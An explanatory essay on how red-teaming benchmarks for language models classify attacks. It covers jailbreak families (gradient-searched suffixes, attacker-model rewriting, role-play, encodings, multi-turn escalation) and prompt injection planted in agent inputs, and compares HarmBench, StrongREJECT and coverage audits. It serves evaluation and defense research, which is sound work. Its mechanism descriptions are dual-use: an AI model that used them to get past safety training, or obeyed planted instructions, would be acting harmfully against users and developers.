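# How attack taxonomies in red-teaming benchmarks shape the defenses built for language models

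## What red-teaming benchmarks test and how they sort attacks

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for hate speech or for help making weapons. Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to get around those refusals to find weaknesses before malicious users do. A red-teaming benchmark makes this repeatable by supplying a list of harmful requests, usually some attacks to apply to them, and a rule for deciding whether an attack worked. The result is a percentage that researchers can use to compare models or defenses.

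The people who build a red-teaming benchmark choose which attacks it includes, and researchers then measure their defenses against those attacks. Critics worry that a defense can score well by stopping the listed attacks and little else. Supporters answer that without a common list, nobody could tell whether defenses were improving. More sceptical critics doubt that any fixed list can measure security at all.

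### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition. The user has a prompt P that asks for something forbidden and submits a modified prompt P′ instead, hoping for an on-topic answer to P. The paper classifies the result as a refusal, an on-topic answer to P, or unclear if the model misunderstood P′ or went off topic.

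In a prompt injection attack, a third party hides instructions in text that an AI agent (a model that can read files, browse the web and operate other software) reads while doing an ordinary task for its user. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts against its user. The taxonomy behind *Opir* (2026), a safety classifier, lists webpages, documents, emails, calendars, images and code repositories as places where such instructions can be hidden.

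Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap, since hidden instructions can also ask for forbidden content. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates how an attack enters from what it aims to do. It counts an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an injection that diverts an agent to another permitted task does not qualify. In the simpler usage, the attacker is the user in a jailbreak and an outsider in a prompt injection.

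### How the main families of attack work

Token-level suffix search is the most mechanical family of attacks. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A program then alters the string step by step. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which shortlists replacement tokens using the model's gradients, a measure of how small changes to the input shift the output. GCG tries a sample of these replacements and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its response by agreeing. The reasoning is that a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to comply.

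The search needs access to a model's internals, but the suffixes it finds can also work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones, counting a success if any suffix in the set worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of 388 harmful behaviors with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Those figures are out of date. Newer models refuse plainly worded harmful requests far more reliably, but Mia and colleagues tested two small open models in 2026 and found that good behavior on plain requests did not imply robustness to jailbreaks.

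A second family of attacks uses another language model to write the prompts. This attacker model rewrites the request, then revises it based on the target's replies. PAIR, a well-known example, refines its attempts in sequence, while TAP branches into a tree of attempts and prunes the unpromising ones. Neither needs access to the target's internals, and both produce readable prose, so their prompts look quite different from an optimized suffix.

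Role-play and persuasion attacks are older, and people first wrote them by hand. The user sets the request inside a fiction, gives the model a character to play, or argues for an answer by appealing to authority or emotion. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to competing objectives. Training teaches the model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, but also to refuse harmful requests. A skilful framing brings the first two objectives into conflict with refusal.

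Encoding attacks disguise a request's wording by putting it in a cipher, a rarely used language, program code or innocent synonyms, so that the model has to recover the meaning. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to mismatched generalization, in which a model learns to read many formats from its general training data but safety training covers far fewer of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem as overfitting, with safety training fitted to the patterns present at training time and weak against unfamiliar ones.

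*Jailbroken* illustrates this mechanism with an experiment on 32 prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. The developers had therefore already used similar requests to inform safety training. New attacks built on the two principles disguised these requests in new ways and succeeded on all 32, against models that were state of the art in 2023.

In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a harmful request across a conversation. Each message may look harmless or go only slightly further than the last, and the model's earlier answers become part of the pressure on it to comply. A check that reads one message at a time can miss the attack. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, most research stays within a single conversation. Attacks split across separate sessions have received little study, and a defender would have to link those sessions to detect them.

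Attacks in the last family reach the model through tools or documents, such as a search result, a file or a message from another agent. Persistent memory adds a difficulty, because an agent may store a planted instruction and act on it later. Separate benchmarks test these attacks. One of them, AgentDojo, places an agent in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a bank, travel booking and Slack) and plants instructions in what the agent reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) examines AgentDojo alongside several other benchmarks.

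These families overlap, so any sorting scheme needs a way to handle attacks that fit more than one. For example, an attacker model running in a loop may well write a role-play prompt, which belongs to one family by how it was found and another by what it contains. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) gives each attack two labels, one for how the attacker searches for a working prompt and one for how the prompt packages its intent. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) classifies GCG as a method of generating attacks but the suffix it produces as obfuscation, on the grounds that the suffix gets past input filtering.

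Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, give a method every label that fits. This choice affects what "coverage" means. Different search programs can produce the same kind of unreadable suffix, so a benchmark built from them would look varied when sorted by program but repetitive when sorted by the resulting suffix.

### Harms and means

Most benchmarks also classify harms, which are easy to confuse with attacks. A hazard taxonomy classifies the harmful outcomes an attacker wants, such as weapons, fraud, hate and invasion of privacy, while an attack taxonomy classifies the means of getting them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat the two as independent dimensions, so that any attack mechanism can be used for any hazard. A benchmark may therefore cover many harms but few attacks, or the reverse.

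*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts its prompts by type of harm and hardly at all by attack technique. It has 12 hazard categories, grouped as physical, nonphysical and contextual, and it presents harmful requests without jailbreaks. A good score shows that a model refuses many kinds of harmful request when asked directly, but it gives little information about how the model responds to jailbreaks.

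The consortium's jailbreak benchmark varies both hazards and attacks. It uses 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and applies twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories in its attack taxonomy. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one category according to its dominant mechanism, which makes coverage easy to count. But the taxonomy includes only attacks that consist of one text message. The benchmark therefore covers a broad range of hazards and a fairly broad range of single-message attacks, but Maple and colleagues state that it excludes multi-turn conversations, images and tool-using agents.

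A benchmark can also be narrow in the hazards it covers. Maple and colleagues mention a security leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research organisation, that covers only offensive cyber operations and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Such a leaderboard would leave hate speech and self-harm untested, however many attacks it applied.

Covering many harms and covering many attack methods reveal different weaknesses. A long list of harms will expose a model that has learned to refuse little besides questions about bombs. It will not expose a defense that detects only optimized suffixes, because that requires testing other attack methods.

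### HarmBench as the model case

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, each a short description of something a model should not do. The researchers wrote them using the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide, and filtered out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons.

HarmBench sorts harmful behaviors into seven semantic categories by type of hazard: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. It also sorts them into four functional categories by the form of the request: 200 standard behaviors, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 110 that come with an image. It includes the contextual behaviors because a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone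 could find with a search engine. One of the researchers searched Google for ten minutes for each of 20 contextual behaviors and found no answers. Half of a comparable sample from an older dataset could be answered by searching.

HarmBench includes 18 attack methods from 12 papers, and its initial study ran them against 33 models and defenses. It has no explicit attack taxonomy, as Hong and colleagues note in their comparison of benchmarks, but its list of methods implies one. Practical constraints influenced which methods were included. Mazeika and colleagues left out two methods that required fine-tuning an attacker model for every behavior, which their computing budget did not allow. They dropped a third because its code gave poor results beyond a few tokens, and a fourth because its developers had not yet released the full code. In the scheme of Iyer and colleagues, all 18 methods have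 the same target, getting past a model's safety behavior, while agent benchmarks test other parts of the scheme.

An evaluation proceeds in three steps. First, the red-teaming method receives the behaviors and generates test cases, the actual inputs meant to elicit each one. This can be slow: GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single test case for a model of 7 billion parameters on one high-end graphics processor. Second, the target model generates a completion for each test case. It does so by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token every time, so that a rerun gives the same text. Third, a classifier reads each completion and judges whether the model exhibited the behavior. The share of successes is the attack success rate, or ASR:

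$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the behavior, $g$ the red-teaming method and $f$ the target model. The method produces $N$ test cases, $x_1$ to $x_N$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the $T$ tokens the model generates in reply to $x_i$. The classifier $c$ compares that text with the behavior and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a method produces ten test cases for one behavior and the classifier returns 1 for three of them, the ASR is 30%. A lower ASR is better for the defender.

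Under the cruder scoring of earlier papers, changing the completion length $T$ could shift ASR by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 tokens. It also splits its behaviors into 410 for testing and 100 for development, with a separate classifier for each set, so that researchers do not tune a method on the classifier later used to evaluate it.

To rank models, Mazeika and colleagues average ASR over the attacks, which means that the mix of methods on the list affects the ranking. They found no model that withstood every attack and no attack that broke every model. (The models were those of 2023 and early 2024, among them Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2.)

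They focused their comparison on defenses built into the model. They set aside filters and other external safeguards because, they said, a fair test of those requires attacks adapted to each safeguard, which a ready-made set of attacks cannot provide.

### Other benchmarks and the problem of the judge

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, was an early shared benchmark for researchers. It contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviors for it to attempt. When Mazeika and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the behaviors, they counted only 58 distinct ones.

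Early scoring was also crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following the GCG paper, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases, such as apologies. A nonsensical reply with none of those phrases would therefore count as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that AdvBench's scoring agreed with human labels about 70% of the time, compared with 93% for HarmBench's own classifier.

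StrongREJECT attacked this weakness directly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts in six categories and scored how useful the answer would be to an attacker:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The first term is 0 if the model refused, which makes the whole score 0. Otherwise the score is the average of two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific the answer was and one for how convincing. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, matching refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the new scoring was off by about 0.01. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, so some well-known attacks had been getting useless answers.

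HarmBench treats capability differently. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the resulting code has errors, because its goal is to measure a model's willingness separately from its skill. The two benchmarks can therefore score the same reply differently without either score being wrong.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) published 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmless behaviors help identify defenses that refuse anything containing an alarming word. The researchers also set up a public archive of working attack prompts and a leaderboard. They standardized how researchers test defenses but deliberately left attack implementations open, because they expected a serious attacker to tailor the attack to the defense.

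An ASR depends on the model, attack, defense, set of requests and judge, and Hong and colleagues argue that researchers should report it as a result for that specific combination. Their measurements show how a low ASR can mislead. In 20.3% of matched cases across five open models, the model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the version rewritten by an attack. The figure for six models behind commercial interfaces was 4.2%. In some of those cases the weaker model could not understand the rewritten request, and its failure was counted as safety.

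High rates of unsafe answers are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, models gave unsafe answers to 18.65% of the attacked prompts, compared with 11.08% of the same requests without an attack. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

### The main kinds of defense

Safety training is the basic defense. Developers fine-tune a model on examples and on human or automated preferences until it refuses harmful requests. Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, and some versions generate new attacks against the model as it learns. HarmBench introduced one such method, R2D2, which trains against GCG.

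A third approach works on internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network as it processes text. Developers edit or steer these patterns so that the model cannot easily produce harmful output, however the prompt is worded. Like training, this requires control of the model.

A filter is a separate classifier or simple rule, outside the model, that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or rewrites them. Its large practical advantage is that it can be added without access to the model's weights. However, filters add delay, block some innocent requests, and miss intent that an attacker has hidden well. A jailbroken model can even encode its answer so that an output filter fails to recognise it. A filter on the final answer also cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken.

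That problem leads defenders to limit what an agent may do, by withholding tools it does not need or requiring a person's approval before it sends money or deletes files. Experiments by Mia and colleagues suggest why such limits matter. In some cases, a defense cleaned up the final answer while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remained compromised.

The defenses also differ in how much they depend on a list of attacks. Adversarial training and filters that learn from example jailbreaks both use such a list as training data. A rule that an agent may not transfer money without confirmation does not need one, and it holds even against uncatalogued attacks, provided the attacker cannot bypass the confirmation.

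## The view that a shared, limited list of attacks makes progress possible

Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced HarmBench, found at least nine different evaluation setups across ten earlier papers on automated red teaming. The papers also compared different sets of attacks, so readers couldn't rank the attacks by comparing results across papers. Reply length alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, so a new defense might appear better only because it was tested with a different length setting.

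The scoring had other faults. Several papers judged an attack by the same metric it had been optimized to satisfy. Mazeika and colleagues also found that many of the existing classifiers they tested misjudged awkward cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, or random harmless paragraphs.

People who favor standard tests conclude that a limited test everyone runs the same way is more useful than varied tests whose results can't be compared. Some of them want tests much narrower than HarmBench.

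### Robustness as a worst case

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, make the fullest argument for narrow tests. They start from a definition of robustness that comes from research on image classifiers:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input and $f$ is the model. $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may submit in place of $x$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much the model's output changes. $\delta^*(x)$ is the largest change that any permitted input can cause, so a smaller value means a more robust model. A single damaging input is enough to make this value large, even if the model handles all the others well.

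For most practical models, no known algorithm can compute this maximum efficiently, so researchers bound it from below and above. An attack that finds a damaging input proves that $\delta^*(x)$ is at least as large as the damage that input causes. A certificate, a mathematical proof covering everything in $C(x)$, gives an upper bound. A failed attack proves very little, because a better attack might have succeeded.

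The definition is clear only if $C(x)$ is clearly specified. For images, researchers usually define $C(x)$ as every image within a small distance of the original, for instance by letting each pixel change by no more than a fixed amount. A program can search that set, and the correct label is known for every image in it, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a cat into a dog.

Language has no equivalent of the distance limit used for images. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Jailbreakers also face no such limit and can type whatever they like. Judging the output is harder too, since people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, whereas an image label is right or wrong. Schwinn and colleagues add that HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted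 text as a failure, although some developers never set out to prevent it. A poor score there may have more to do with a design choice than with attacks.

They propose breaking the problem into smaller ones with clear answers. Researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. They would then know that a successful input exists, so failing to find one would show that the attack was too weak. This check would be useful because the automated attacks available in early 2025 often failed even against undefended models. Human jailbreakers outperformed these attacks, so a low attack success rate from them was weak evidence of safety.

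Schwinn and colleagues also call for open models, public leaderboards and shared attack code. They want researchers to test a new defense against a broad set of well-documented attacks, not just the latest one. So they would mainly narrow the attacker's goal, while the list of attacks could still be long.

### One forbidden word

Every defense needs a definition of unacceptable output and a way to enforce it, and a failure on an ordinary benchmark could come from either. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) tests enforcement alone by making the definition about as simple as possible. An output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

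The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to bring up the word. They then fine-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters to avoid it. Before fine-tuning, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. With the better of two training methods, they avoided it every time. When the researchers added suffixes found by GCG, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

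Next the researchers tried adversarial training, adding ten GCG suffixes to the training data. The trained models completely resisted a new batch of suffixes, but GCG had found those by attacking the models before this training. When the researchers reran GCG on the trained models, the defense failed. Two defenses that process the prompt before the model reads it followed the same pattern. The table shows the share of prompts on which the models avoided the word, so higher is better for the defender.

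| Defense | Suffixes prepared in advance | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0% to 8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Blocking improbable text | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |

A reader who saw only the middle column would think all three defenses were nearly perfect. The defenses only had to keep one word out of a model's output, so a careless judge or a vague definition of harm cannot explain their collapse. If a defense fails at this simple task, there is little reason to trust it with something as hard to define as dangerous advice.

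Passing the test would prove much less, because a rule that deletes any output containing "purple" solves the problem and does nothing about weapons or fraud. Adversarial training also had a benefit that the percentages don't show, which is that it made the attack take more computation. On one of the models, GCG needed a suffix of 20 tokens and 100 search steps before any fine-tuning, but 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. All three models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date as a guide to current systems.

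### The precedent of image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has already used standard, narrow tests for several years. Small changes to an image's pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. In the standard version of this threat, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount, which bounds the $L_\infty$ norm of the change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range. A second version bounds the $L_2$ norm, which measures the overall size of the change. The score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

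Even when researchers agreed on the threat, their results were not comparable because they each chose and tuned their own attacks. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. They tested 49 models from recent papers on defenses and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Several defenses that claimed the best results in the field were weaker than an adversarially trained model from 2018.

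This is probably the best evidence for a common list, because the same four attacks, run on every defense, exposed much false progress that separate evaluations had missed. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations, around a standard set of attacks. They excluded three kinds of defense: those that leave an attacker no usable gradient, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimization for every image. Such defenses often make the standard attacks less effective without making the model much more robust. The researchers acknowledged that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every defense.

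They also added a warning for results that AutoAttack might have got wrong. It appears when an attack that ignores gradients does better than the attacks that use them, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. One model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.5% and triggered the warning, and a simple follow-up attack lowered the figure to 7.4%.

The leaderboard lets researchers measure the field's progress. The adversarially trained model from 2018 kept 44.04% of its CIFAR-10 labels correct under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 models on the same leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, and the best reaches 75.28%. But the robust models label ordinary images less accurately than standard models of the same or similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 percentage points according to Bunzel.

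RobustBench is only a partial precedent for language models. It fixes the set of inputs an attacker may use, then searches that set as thoroughly as it can for successful attacks. A jailbreak benchmark does nearly the opposite, fixing the attacks but leaving the permitted inputs open, so its list is a sample from a set that nobody has defined. A strong result on RobustBench is at least evidence about a stated threat, which a strong result on a list of jailbreaks is not.

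### Whether robustness carried over to other threats

Even a well-defined threat can be the wrong one to study. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing have to get past copyright detectors, but they can crop the video noticeably because their viewers will tolerate it.

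Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped introduce norm-bounded changes as a research problem. According to the paper, he and his colleagues meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would generalize. Instead, the best solutions came from training more or less directly on the metric, and they did not seem to work against other threats.

Gilmer and colleagues gave an example using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The leading defense had survived many attempts to break it under the standard rules. When the researchers let an attacker change the background pixels freely but not the digit, its robust accuracy fell to 0%. The defense was never claimed to withstand changes that large. But a person could still read the digits, so the same kind of change would be enough for an attacker trying to slip a forbidden image past a filter.

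Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well training against one type of attack protects models against others. They trained models against $L_\infty$ attacks of increasing size, then tested them on six attacks left out of training, including artificial fog, snow and elastic warping. They scored each model's accuracy on an attack relative to the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack, with 100 meaning the two were equal.

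| Largest pixel change used in training | Score against $L_\infty$ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a point, training against the standard $L_\infty$ attacks also helped against unforeseen ones, tripling the average score against them. But raising the training size from 8 to 16 increased the $L_\infty$ score by 6.5 points and lowered the unforeseen score by 4.7. A researcher who looked only at the $L_\infty$ score would have picked the model trained at 16, which was less protected against unforeseen attacks on average.

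The accompanying drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 79.8% to 74.5%, probably does not explain the loss. When Kang and colleagues doubled the size of the $L_2$ attacks used in training from 1,200 to 2,400, accuracy on unaltered images fell by a similar amount, yet the score against unforeseen attacks rose from 46.8 to 50.7. The choice of training attack seems to have mattered more. Training against both kinds at once took twice the computation and barely helped, with a score of 50.9.

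*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) later found the same gap on a larger scale, testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Defenses had improved on average across the attacks, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that hurt it most.

Supporters of narrow tests can accept all these results. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defenses against threats they were not trained for. They think a defense should be judged on the protection its developers claim, and that other threats should have separate leaderboards. They describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues concede that clear rules produced a great deal of follow-up research, but they doubt that much of it had to do with security.

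Kang and colleagues' figures suggest that both sides are partly right. Researchers using the standard test arrived at a defense that gave some protection against other attacks, but their scores kept improving after that protection had begun to fall. Only a second test, with attacks kept out of training, could show when the decline began. Language-model defenses trained against a listed attack, such as R2D2, may have the same problem.

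### When a narrow test misleads

Kim and colleagues, who advocate simple tests, also showed how easily a defense can be built to satisfy a benchmark's definition of harm. The toxicity test in the DecodingTrust benchmark scores outputs with an automated detector, and they used the same detector to filter outputs. Measured toxicity for five models, which had ranged from 32% to 92.1%, fell to zero with no loss on a standard reading-comprehension test. No other defense could improve on that score, but the filter would still let through toxic text that the detector misses.

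When HarmBench's classifier was used as a filter in the same way, it made the opposite error, rejecting 64.3% of one model's answers to the reading-comprehension questions, which were harmless. Kim and colleagues warn that further gains on such benchmarks may only bring defenses closer to a flawed definition, and they want researchers to test the definitions as well.

RobustBench partly guards against defenses that are fitted to its attacks. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the listed models by other means, and the leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result alongside the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. These outside attacks can correct an inflated score, but only within the threat model that the leaderboard covers.

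Schwinn and colleagues worry most about attacks that nobody has thought to include. They cite work from 2024 in which simple rewording, such as putting a request in the past tense, jailbroke most of the leading models of the time. People found that weakness after automated attacks had missed it. Schwinn and colleagues also point out that a real attacker faces a whole system, including filters and monitoring around the model, and may find a way in that no test of the model alone would reveal. They expect most new threats to lack a formal definition as models turn into agents with new uses, so researchers will have to find those threats by studying real systems before anyone can write a simple test for them.

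## The view that benchmarks leave out too many kinds of attack

Some critics accept that researchers need shared benchmarks but think the lists of attacks are too short and too alike. MLCommons (2026) complains that many benchmarks give no principled reason for including some attacks and omitting others, so an outside auditor cannot tell whether the selection represents the real threats. Benchmark scores cannot show this either, because they cover only the attacks that researchers ran. Finding the gaps requires a list of attacks compiled independently of any benchmark.

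Iyer and colleagues compiled such a list in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, published in May 2026. They compared six public benchmarks with the list and concluded that the benchmarks cover at most a quarter of it.

### From 932 papers to 24 cells

The researchers began with 932 papers, posted between 2023 and April 2026, on attacks against language models in use. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract every named attack from each paper, which gave 6,366 mentions. Many of these were the same attack under different names (GCG alone had 29 names across 376 papers), so the researchers standardized the names and merged duplicates, which left 2,521 groups.

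The researchers then sorted the groups into a tree-shaped taxonomy with 507 leaves, each representing a specific kind of attack. They placed some groups by matching names and used Gemini to place the rest by mechanism. After a manual check, they dropped 161 groups that were out of scope or were not attacks. Attacks from the papers fell under 401 of the leaves. The other 106 leaves came from threat modeling, and no paper in the collection mentioned them.

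Each leaf belongs to one cell of a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets: getting past safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. These targets draw on STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use. The columns are techniques, which Iyer and colleagues define by the defense that would stop them.

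| Technique | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always respects the order of authority among its instructions |
| Persuasion | Safety training that withstands social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | A model that correctly decodes any disguised text |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on images, sound and text |
| Indirect injection | A model that never mistakes outside data for instructions from its user or developer |
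| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

An attack that gets a model to write malicious code belongs in the safety row, while one that gets an agent to run the code belongs in the hijacking row. A content filter might stop the first attack, but stopping the second requires access controls.

To place a benchmark on the grid, the researchers read its documentation, matched each of its attack methods to a leaf and looked up that leaf's cell. They counted a cell as fully covered if the benchmark had at least five methods there or a dedicated set of tests, and as partly covered if it had one to four methods.

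### Six cells covered, eighteen empty

HarmBench covers cells only in the safety row. It fully covers obfuscation, which includes GCG, and persuasion, which includes PAIR and TAP, and partly covers the instructional and cross-modal cells. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a second benchmark for prompt injection against agents with tools, cover indirect injection in the hijacking and information rows. Together, the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or four without the partly covered ones. Iyer and colleagues also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no cells because all three test obfuscation or persuasion against safety training.

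The paper says that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy separate cells. Its detailed mapping does separate HarmBench from the two agent benchmarks, but it puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. So on this grid, jailbreak benchmarks do not overlap with agent benchmarks, while benchmarks of the same type overlap heavily. The total of six is still correct.

The service-disruption row and the model-internals column are entirely empty and account for nine of the 18 empty cells. Eight others cover hijacking an agent or extracting information by means other than planted instructions, as when a user talks an agent into misusing a tool. The last covers using planted instructions to obtain harmful content.

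Service-disruption attacks waste a model's computing time or degrade its answers. Iyer and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. Another attack, ThinkTrap, used five requests a minute to cut a service to 1% of its capacity. A judge that looks for harmful content would score both as failed attacks, so adding them to HarmBench's list would not help. A benchmark for them has to record tokens, delays and costs.

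The gap in the model-internals column is less convincing support for this view. These attacks interfere with a model's internal activity or with the probabilities it assigns to the next token. One of them succeeded on 96% of AdvBench behaviors, compared with 69% for GCG. But many require more control than customers of a hosted model have, and Iyer and colleagues concede that a definition limited to the model's ordinary inputs would exclude several of them. These attacks matter most to people who release a model's weights.

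### What the coverage figure measures

Coverage rises from 25% to about 80% if each cell is weighted by the number of leaves it contains, because the safety row, where HarmBench's cells are, holds 74% of all leaves. Iyer and colleagues reject this weighting because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have studied an area, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. For example, a hundred varieties of jailbreak test don't help an operator worried about runaway computing bills.

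That is a fair objection, but giving every cell equal weight is no better justified. Splitting the persuasion column in two would change the percentage even if the benchmarks stayed the same. Five of the 24 cells contain no leaves, yet one of them, extracting information through indirect injection, is among the six cells that the benchmarks cover, which suggests that the sorting missed something. Without the five empty cells, the benchmarks cover five of 19, or 26%, so the empty cells do not explain the low figure. However the techniques are grouped, none of the six benchmarks tests service disruption.

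The 80% figure is the share of leaves in cells where some benchmark tests something, and a benchmark can fully cover a cell with five methods. The safety row has roughly 375 leaves and HarmBench has 18 methods, so the share of attack types that anyone has tested must be far lower.

Language models did much of the sorting, but the researchers placed the benchmarks by hand, which limits how much the models' sorting affects the audit. The boundaries between categories are still uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted 200 of the attacks again, it chose the same row for 94.5% of them but the same cell for only 80.5%. Two human experts, working separately on 115 attacks, agreed on the cell for 86.1%. For example, Iyer and colleagues file OverThink under instructional attacks, although it plants decoy problems in outside material, which sounds more like indirect injection.

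Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks in 13 papers that an expert checked, and all nine were lesser-known. This is a weakness because the list is meant to show what other people overlook.

The papers came from a database run by Promptfoo, a maker of red-teaming software, which does not publish its criteria for choosing them. An independent survey cited 26 attack papers within the database's scope, but the database included only eight of them. Iyer and colleagues found that their taxonomy already covered the techniques from the other 18, so the omissions may matter little. Iyer and colleagues work for a security vendor, and such companies stand to gain if customers think public tests are inadequate. But the researchers released their mappings, so anyone can check the main finding against the benchmarks' documentation.

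### Where multi-turn attacks fall on the grid

The grid has no column for the number of turns. The taxonomy puts multi-turn attacks in a branch for deception and psychological manipulation, next to role-play and social engineering, so most of them presumably belong in the persuasion column. HarmBench gets full credit for persuasion against safety training, even though each of its test cases is a single input. PAIR and TAP revise their prompts over many rounds, but the attack HarmBench scores is still one message.

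A benchmark can therefore fill the persuasion cell without containing any multi-turn attacks, and adding a hundred would not change the map. The audit by Iyer and colleagues can identify a cell that nobody tests, but not a large gap within a covered cell.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) sorts the same attacks differently. Its "data poisoning" family covers attacks that corrupt the context of a conversation, although the term usually refers to tampering with training data. Gradual escalation over several turns is one of three techniques in that family. An auditor using this scheme would at least have a named category in which to look for multi-turn attacks, separate from persuasion.

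### Tests and defenses outside the audit

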